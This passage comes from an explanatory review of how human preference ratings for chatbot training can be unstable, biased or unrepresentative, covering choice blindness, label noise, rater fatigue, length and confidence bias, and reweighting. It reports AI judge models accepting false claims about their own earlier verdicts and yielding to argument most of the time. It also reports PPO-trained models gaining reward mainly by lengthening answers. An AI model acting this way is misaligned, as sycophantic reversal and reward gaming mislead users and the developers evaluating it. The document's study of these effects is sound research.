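It is doubtful that the measure captures inconsistency, though even 11% would be a lot if it did. The dataset's prompts deliberately run from harmless to dangerous. A rater who tells them apart will give widely varying scores within a theme and be counted as inconsistent, whereas a rater who is alarmed by anything to do with children would look consistent. Some flips are also bound to occur when only five people judge a borderline prompt, and the paper gives no comparison figure for a randomly chosen half of the raters. The result is good evidence that verdicts on borderline prompts depend on who is rating, but much weaker evidence that the removed ratings were meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model.

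### Swapped choices

Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) approached the problem through choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice when their choice has been swapped for another option. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of trials.

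Wu recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. For half of the choices, Wu then showed the participant one answer alone on a new page, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer under the same heading. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

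The written reasons suggest that people remembered more than the 91% implies. In 69 of the 200 cases, the participant raised no objection to the swap but gave a reason that described the answer they had really chosen. In 42 cases, the reason drew on the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer example, and another 71 reasons were too vague to trace to either answer. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including some who described them only in the questionnaire at the end.

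Wu changed the page shown after the choice, not the choice itself, so the 91% is not an error rate for training labels. Someone can pick an answer for a good reason and then trust the page, so failing to notice the swap reveals little about whether they would pick the same answer again. Showing the original pair a second time would test that directly, and Wu lists it as future work. The experiment does more to undermine the safeguard of asking raters to explain their choices, which is a poor check if people will readily explain choices they never made.

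Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI models acting as judges. For each of 200 prompts, the model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, then received a friendly message that treated the other answer as its choice. Nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the model's first reply contained only its choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that some models were detecting the mistake by checking their earlier text. When the message instead stated the model's choice correctly but argued for the other answer, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind those of late 2026. An AI judge that scores each pair once never receives a follow-up message, so these weaknesses matter mainly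 for judges that discuss their verdicts over several turns.

### Wrong labels and the reward signal

In a third experiment, Wu tested how much wrong labels would harm reward models. Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF's 160,800 comparisons after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of them. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels.

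Accuracy, or how often the reward model scored the chosen answer higher, barely changed at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one.

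The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and a random share s of labels are then swapped. The data will show A winning with probability

s + (1 − 2s)p

If p is 90% and s is 20%, A wins 74% of the time in the data. The fitted score difference falls by more than half, from log 9, or 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, but A still has the higher score, so accuracy is unaffected. With enough data, random swaps never reverse the order as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. Best-of-N uses only the order, so the swaps would not affect it. In the standard objective, halving every reward has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, so the developer could compensate with a smaller β. With limited ratings, random errors make the scores less reliable, so the developer needs more ratings to get the same quality.

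Wu also generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The reward model trained on the original labels stood in for real preference. By its scores, the improvement from this selection fell from 0.335 with unswapped labels to about zero with half of them swapped, as expected, since half-swapped labels contain no information about preference. The corrupted models' own scores for the winning answer still rose as they picked from more answers, because the highest of several scores rises with the number of candidates, whatever the scores mean. A developer who watched only the predicted reward would therefore see apparent progress from a reward model trained on meaningless labels.

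Errors did far more damage when Wu concentrated them on close pairs. After Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. Wu considers it realistic to concentrate errors on close pairs because judgments of them are the least stable. However, a rater with no preference between two answers would pick the "wrong" one only half the time. Swapping every close pair simulates raters who are reliably wrong, and such bias is a more serious problem than arbitrary choice.

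### What an unstable choice is worth

Showing people the same pair twice gives the most direct evidence of whether their preferences are stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) studied whether people like chatbot answers that use stored information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They picked the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

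This test was very small. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 77%, but the comparisons came from only ten people, so the interval should be wider. The difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties rather than reversals. On the other hand, the researchers picked pairs whose answers differed substantially, and choices between more similar answers might have been less stable.

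Taken at face value, the 68% repeat rate fits two different accounts of how raters choose. If raters had an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer in every pair, they would repeat their choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Converse's black-and-white model gives the same result if raters have a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. A third round of ratings would not distinguish between them, because under both, all three choices would match on 52% of pairs.

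For training, it may not matter much which account is right. If raters lean towards one answer and choose it 80% of the time, many ratings will put the answers in the right order. If they have no preference and choose at random, their ratings will pull the fitted score difference towards zero, which is correct. Either way, the instability is noise, and more ratings will reduce its effect. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on that weak preference can be defensible. But they object that some unstable choices follow a pattern set by something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of the answers, and more ratings would only reinforce it.

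In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers in random positions and showed no overall tendency to pick the first or the second. The study also tracked how people read, and raters who went back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree with other raters, as one would expect if they found those pairs close.

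Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of reworded prompts in PluriHarms, and raters scored the plainly harmless pair most consistently. That pair asked about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and 89% of raters scored its two prompts within 15 points of each other, compared with 58% for the reactor pair. But recognising a harmless question is much easier than choosing the better of two competent answers.

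Pooled preferences can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human ratings into random halves and estimated people's preferences about ad placement from each half. The two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. This supports the view that individual instability averages out, although the halves would agree just as well if all the raters shared a bias.

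Practice might make preferences more stable, but probably only under unusual conditions. Economists tried for years to eliminate the inconsistency between which bets people choose and how they price them. According to Slovic, they finally succeeded in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People rarely rate chatbot answers under similar conditions.

Developers could measure stability at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 job of 10,000 ratings. Widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats. A reliable estimate for one rater takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items, so the check works better for paid raters who rate hundreds of pairs than for users who each rate a few.

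## Rater fatigue, haste and bias toward surface features

Repeating an item does not expose an error that a rater makes every time, and pooling does not remove one that many raters share.

### What averaging removes

Averaging N independent ratings divides their random error by the square root of N but does not reduce a bias that the raters share. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 53% of the time. With 100 raters, the standard error of that share is 5 percentage points, which is too large to reveal the bias. With 10,000, it is half a point, and the preference for the longer answer is clear. The Bradley–Terry model converts this preference into a score difference of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, which tuning can then magnify. At β = 0.1, the exact solution of the standard objective multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 3.3.

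Some errors are shared only within a group. Raters at one contractor read the same instructions and work to the same deadlines, so they may make similar mistakes. If N raters work in equal groups of n, and the errors of any two raters in a group have correlation ρ, they are worth only this many independent raters:

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 raters in five groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Making each group ten times larger would raise this only to about 50, while dividing the original 1,000 into 100 groups of 10 would raise it to 526. The 0.1 is illustrative, because researchers have not directly measured the correlation among preference raters.

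### Fatigue

Rater fatigue was a problem in interactive evolutionary computation well before it was one for chatbots. In this method, a program produces variations on an image or a sound, a person picks the best, and the program generates the next round from those. Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey treated user fatigue as a central obstacle, because people tire long before the search has finished. Preference training spreads the judging over many people, but a paid rater may still judge hundreds of pairs.

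Some detailed recent measurements come from sentiment labeling, a different task from preference rating. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and the typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9.

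Fatigue would explain all of this, but it is not the only possible explanation. About 15% of the final labels were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. In random order, that mix would produce runs of the same label averaging 1.6 tweets, so the later runs are only slightly longer than chance, and a few more neutral tweets could account for the difference. Changes in speed also did not match changes in agreement, since raters sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady.

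The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework led the students to spread the later batches over more days. But some of the near-perfect agreement may come from students sitting together and conferring. If so, the students' care declined less than the drop in agreement suggests.

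Direct evidence about fatigue in preference raters is much scarcer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, without data of their own, that sustained strain changes what raters like. Someone who has spent weeks on prompts about abuse or self-harm might start to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Colleagues working under the same conditions would shift together, so checking whether raters agree would not reveal the change.

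They set out five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation rises with the amount of distressing material the rater has seen. Testing it requires work histories that only the companies and their contractors hold. The other four concern the resulting models:

- The emotional style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
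- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should spend more of an answer on validation, and less on steering the user towards help.
- On borderline safety prompts, they should lean towards supportive conversation over a standard refusal.

A company that deliberately designed a warm chatbot could produce all four of these patterns, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk partly acknowledge. The evidence that the work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people see far more violent material than most preference raters do.

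### Haste, pay and AI assistance

Pay per task gives raters a reason to hurry unless the employer can detect careless work. Ghafouri and colleagues use a price of 50 cents a comparison in their cost estimate for repeated items. At that rate, a rater who reads carefully and takes two minutes per comparison earns $15 an hour, while one who rushes and takes one minute earns $30.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time spent waiting. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Most (87%) said they regularly received tasks they had not been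 adequately trained for. These workers did many kinds of data work, not just preference rating, and a union's survey may attract people with complaints. The survey also relied on workers' own views of their accuracy and did not measure it directly.

Irregular work adds to the pressure. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), the Chinese technology writer 科技迷M (2026) describes a contractor for Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Her first project stopped after two days, and managers later cancelled it. When Mercor offered her another, scoring chatbot conversations for tone and instruction-following, she started that Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep.

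Some raters hand the work to a chatbot. Cox (2026) reported this in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media on 22 September and based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. One had used AI and shared an apparent termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that people used AI "all the time" and lost their jobs for it. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Reviewers may not use automatic AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of someone's work. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted that they often chose at random without reading the answers.

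These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is or how often the AI chose between answers rather than writing text. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has much better numbers, though for research studies rather than chatbot training. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who worked on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, to 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over three years. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but the top 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Slightly more than half of the assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check.

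If chatbots supplied 1% of raters' choices, the damage to pooled preferences would be small. If people split evenly between a long and a short answer, and the chatbot always picked the long one, the long answer's share would rise from 50% to 50.5%. With 20% assistance, it would rise to 60%. The rate of assistance may well be higher in contract rating than on Prolific, because Sehgal and colleagues found more of it in longer and better-paid studies. They also had no histories from other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the workers used at least monthly. Raters who asked the same chatbot would also make correlated errors, because they would all get its biases.

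Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. They paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions visibly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. Excluding the 21 heaviest AI users would have cut the assisted share from 1% to 0.4%, so tracking individual workers across jobs looks more promising than checking single answers, provided the platform can identify those workers.

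### Length

Even a rested and honest rater may judge by what is easiest to see. Length is the best-studied case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of comparisons: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and AI-generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). The longer answer won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question correlated at 0.72 with length. The reward model learned little from most comparisons, and its confident predictions usually tracked length.

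PPO training lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230. The reward also rose, but almost entirely because the answers were longer. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the reward improvement remained. For RLCD, 27% remained, and for Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit, 53% remained.

They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the reward model.

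Any preference the judges had for length cannot fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer WebGPT answers than length-only training did (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the generator had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Favouring longer answers is therefore not purely a bias, since they often contain more useful information, but ratings alone cannot separate that information from padding.

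### Confident tone, style and position

Accuracy is easier to separate from style, because someone can check the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make chatbots answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of online workers gave each answer an overall score, and another marked specific errors. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer sounded confident. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers.

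The researchers did the checking knowing what they were testing, which weakens the comparison somewhat. But inattention probably doesn't explain the workers' errors. In a related experiment with similar workers, Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong question, and the workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad overall impression seems to have affected the specific ratings. Factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals did.

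Confidence and overall score had a correlation of 0.68, which could mean that raters reward confidence or that good answers sound confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. This is weak evidence about RLHF, since the models differed in many other ways and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

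Reward models can also learn to favor certain styles. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label the features of the dialogues in HH-RLHF, then measured how each feature affected the score from an open reward model. With the other labelled features held equal, eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher and harmless text 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. An earlier version of the reward model, trained on other preference data, scored eloquent text 1.40 points higher, so adding the HH-RLHF comparisons reduced that bias. Rewriting text in a more positive tone made the reward model's scores more likely to contradict the human choice. The model had 435 million parameters, far fewer than the AI judges in 2026 training recipes, which may weigh style differently.

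Bias toward an answer's position on screen is the easiest of these to correct. De Langis and colleagues found no overall tendency among their raters to pick the first or second answer, but even a strong tendency would do little harm if the developer randomised the order. Each answer would appear in the favoured position about half the time, so the bias would add noise rather than consistently favour one kind of answer. No similar fix works for length or tone, because they are part of the answer itself. A developer can stop raters rewarding bold type and bullet points by showing both answers as plain text, but will then learn nothing about when a list helps.

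### Remedies and their costs

Repeated items and breaks address noise more than bias. Breaks should help if fatigue is the problem, but Abdulmumin and colleagues did not vary them, so their results don't show how much agreement a break would restore.

Per-rater calibration corrects for people who use a scale differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a line for each rater:

predicted score = a × reward + b

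The slope a is larger for raters who spread their scores out, and the offset b is larger for generous ones. A line fitted to a few scores is unreliable, so the method pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much the true values vary between raters and V is the uncertainty of this rater's estimate. If the average slope is 10, a rater's own estimate is 16, and τ² and V are both 9, the weight is 0.5 and the corrected slope is 13. More ratings might cut V to 3, which would move the slope to 14.5.

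On PRISM scores from 1,394 raters, this method reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3, or 8.6%. Fitting each rater separately, without pulling towards the average, reduced it by 7.0%. Much of the benefit came from the offset, which captures how generously each rater scores, and would have appeared even with a meaningless reward model. The method needs no retraining, but it requires stable rater identities and several scores from each person. It also made predictions worse for two of the three Llama-family models tested.

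Calibration did not improve predictions of which answer a rater would prefer; accuracy stayed at 68.3%. It could hardly have helped, because stretching or shifting one person's scores doesn't change their order. It also can't remove a bias that all raters share. If everyone adds five points for a confident tone, the average includes those five points, and the method moves each person's scores towards that average.

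Bias toward length needs a different correction. Singhal and colleagues tried several. The table shows average length in tokens, with the win rate against ordinary PPO in brackets. A dash means there was no usable result.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| β raised from 0.04 to 0.12 | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rewards rescaled in each batch | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
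| Direct penalty on length | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Comparisons balanced by length | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

Balancing means discarding comparisons until longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. It worked very well on Stack, where the answers became shorter than the starting model's and still won more often. On WebGPT it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Adding mismatched pairs, in which an answer to the right question is preferred to an answer to a different one, halved the reward model's correlation with length on WebGPT without lowering its accuracy. No correction worked on every dataset, though some of the losses may be smaller than they look, because a judge that favours long answers will penalise any method that shortens them.

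Rubrics can direct raters' attention to accuracy, but they don't give raters the means to check it. The workers who missed errors in confident answers were answering a specific yes-or-no question about factual accuracy. Rubrics can also introduce bias, as InstructGPT's instruction to reward humility may have done. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated raters, who cost more.

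A small expert audit may be a better use of money than more ordinary ratings, because it can measure the bias directly. Suppose ordinary raters report factual errors in 10% of confident answers and the true rate is 20%. By checking 300 of those answers, experts could estimate the true rate to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to reveal the gap. Another 10,000 ordinary ratings would only make the incorrect 10% estimate more precise.

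## Who the raters are

The third assumption behind preference training is that raters resemble the people who use the generator, or at least want the same things. Even careful and honest raters can prefer different answers than users do.

### Raters, users and everyone else

Ratings can be unrepresentative because raters differ from users, because users differ from everyone the outputs affect, or because users who give feedback differ from those who don't.

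InstructGPT's raters were unusually young and well educated, judging by the 19 of about 40 contractors who answered a voluntary survey from Ouyang and colleagues. About three-quarters of the 19 were under 35, none was 65 or over, and almost 90% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. The contractors who didn't reply may have been different. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries used another group, whom Stiennon and colleagues described as more likely to be White and American.

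Hiring narrowed the range of opinion further. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. This screening removes careless candidates, but also some who sincerely disagree.

A generator can affect people who never use it, such as a tenant whose landlord writes to them with a chatbot. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI's customers didn't represent everyone affected, and might not want what their own users wanted. For example, a company might prefer a model that keeps people on its platform longer. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving a minority group's ratings more weight on text that disproportionately affects that group.

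Asking users for ratings makes the raters more representative of users, but those who respond may still differ from those who don't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reports that people in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback by January 2024. But suppose 10,000 users see an answer and 80% of them like it. If 1% of those who like it click thumbs up and 5% of those who dislike it click thumbs down, the developer receives 80 positive ratings and 100 negative ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering out careless ratings by estimating how attentive each user is, but that would not help here because everyone who clicked was sincere.

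### A worked example of reweighting

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are over 60, but only 10% of its raters are. Someone asks how to change a phone setting. Answer A explains every step, and answer B is one short sentence. Suppose also that 80% of people over 60 prefer A, compared with 40% of younger people. Across all users, A should win with 60% of the vote.

With 1,000 raters, A loses by 440 votes to 560. To correct this, the developer gives each rater a weight equal to their age group's share of users divided by its share of raters. The weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for people over 60 and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for everyone else.

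| Group | Raters | Votes for A | Votes for B | Weight | Weighted A | Weighted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 400 | 100 |
| 60 or under | 900 | 360 | 540 | 0.56 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 | 560 | | 600 | 400 |

In training, the developer would multiply the loss on each comparison by the rater's weight. This correction can change the tuned model a great deal. At β = 0.1, the exact solution of the standard objective would multiply B's odds against A by about 11 without the weights, but would multiply A's odds against B by about 58 with them.

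Someone still has to decide which population the raters should represent. Weighting raters to resemble current users leaves out people who are affected by the chatbot but don't use it, such as a tenant whose landlord does. It also leaves out people who stopped using the chatbot because it served them badly.

### What reweighting cannot repair

Weights make the result less precise, because a few people count for a lot. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision is

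(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example this is 360, so weighting reduces the effective sample by almost two-thirds. With 50 raters, only five would be over 60, and each would account for a tenth of the result. Even if the younger raters split exactly 40% to 60%, A would fail to win about 26% of the time. If nobody over 65 rates anything, as may have been the case for InstructGPT, there are no ratings from that group to weight.

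Asking a language model to answer as a member of the missing group may not fill such gaps. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested this approach on American opinion surveys. Replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2% of the size of their error, and the movement was not reliably towards the group's real views.

Reweighting also assumes that the people in a group who rate are like those who don't. A 70-year-old who does paid tasks online is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age, and giving this person's ratings five times the weight doesn't correct for the difference.

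The traits that developers record may explain little of what people want. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to predict 2,614 people's judgments of texts, such as how offensive or polite they were. Adding age, gender, race and education hardly improved predictions for people the model had not seen in training. For people it had seen, adding each person's identification number improved predictions much more than adding the four traits. Raj tested whether six recorded traits were related to how PRISM raters used the scoring scale. Only gender had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how generously people scored.

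Despite these results, demographics can still affect the pooled verdict. If 53% of one group and 47% of another prefer answer A, knowing someone's group barely helps predict that person's choice, but the mix of groups still decides which answer wins. Sometimes the mix matters little. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose between two courses of action in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. The raters' tendency to choose actions that showed a given trait was consistent across the recorded groups.

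### Do models take on their raters' opinions?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of 60 groups of Americans. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center and nine models, all now long out of date. Its measure of similarity is 1 when a model's distribution of answers matches a group's exactly, and falls towards 0 as the answers move further apart on the scale of answer options.

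The untuned models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income people, but a tuned model from AI21 Labs showed no such shift. OpenAI's original GPT-3 had a similarity score of 0.774 for liberals and 0.773 for conservatives. The later text-davinci-003, tuned with human feedback, scored 0.721 and 0.683, so tuning moved the model away from both groups, but further from conservatives. The scores fell partly because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, whereas people in any group disagree.

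Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups closest in opinion to OpenAI's models resembled InstructGPT's contractors, but cautioned that OpenAI had not disclosed who rated its commercial models. The resemblance is also loose, because the contractor survey did not cover politics, income or religion, and most respondents were not American.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) challenges the survey method itself. The researchers gave 43 models questions from a US census survey and found that the models favoured answer options in certain positions or with certain labels, such as "A". When the researchers randomised the order of the options, the answers were close to uniformly random. Such a model will seem to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. This may explain the results for untuned models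 better than those for text-davinci-003, whose answers were so one-sided. Santurkar and colleagues report that their findings held when they changed the order of the options.

A later study of reward models, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), reached a different result. It converted seven open reward models' scores for survey answers into probabilities, which most closely matched the answers of less formally educated people from the American South. The models' rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67 overall, but only 0.42 for education groups. The method may also have the weakness that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues identified, since small gaps between scores produce nearly uniform answers. These studies therefore don't establish that preference training gives models their raters' politics.

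Training models on different groups' ratings is a better test, because the researcher controls who the raters are. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. Tuning on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times that difference, so tuning on any ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did.

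Ali and colleagues also found that models tuned on White participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores may reflect standards closer to those of the White participants, so the result doesn't show that their judgments were better. The researchers checked the scoring against human experts and found 85% agreement, but that doesn't show whose standards the experts applied.

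### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who gives feedback as well as what they prefer. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the UK and US populations by age, ethnicity and gender. Participants described themselves and their values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer. The researchers encouraged people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, so the differences between participants are probably larger than they would be in everyday use.

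The ranking of models depended on who did the rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven higher in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings. People also chose different topics (older participants, for example, asked more about elections and travel), so the choice of raters can affect which prompts a developer collects as well as which answers are preferred.

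Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each picked one model for everybody. In the US sample, panels of 100 men tended to pick models that the whole population liked less than those picked by representative panels of 100 people. Panels of 100 White people did slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not White, which a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would miss.

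No choice of panel could have satisfied everyone. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared, usually against three others, it received the highest score 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred another model. Including those people in the sample doesn't settle how a single score should account for their preferences.

PRISM's sample also has gaps. All the participants spoke English and did paid tasks online, and they lean towards White, Western and educated people.

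### Answers that nobody offers

Even a perfectly representative panel can choose only between the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, the ratings can't show that difference, no matter how the developer weights them.

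The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between a default answer from a Llama model and three answers selected to express different values. One set of prompts contrasted traditional with secular values, and another contrasted physical and economic security with self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models were nearly all secular and favoured self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

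The 41% probably overstates the mismatch. Each person's score on a dimension rests on about seven choices, or fewer if they sometimes picked the default answer, because the main analysis excluded those choices. With so few choices, scores would vary widely even if people picked at random. This problem doesn't affect the finding about the candidate answers. Among sets of four answers drawn independently from one model, only 15% included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised security.

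To fix this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. They then tuned Llama models towards each of the four values, using prompts from PRISM and an AI judge to pick the preferred answers. Models tuned on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, beat the untuned ones only about half the time, no better than chance. Those tuned on the deliberately varied answers won about 70–90% of the time. The same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so these figures show that models can learn a preference from varied answers, but not that people would notice the change.

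The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their opinions differ. By comparison, Anthropic's HH-RLHF came from 115 raters working only in English, with one rater per prompt.

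### From crowd workers to professionals

Developers are also increasingly choosing unrepresentative raters on purpose. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruiting programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour, ten times the median wage that AWU-CWA and TechEquity found among data workers.

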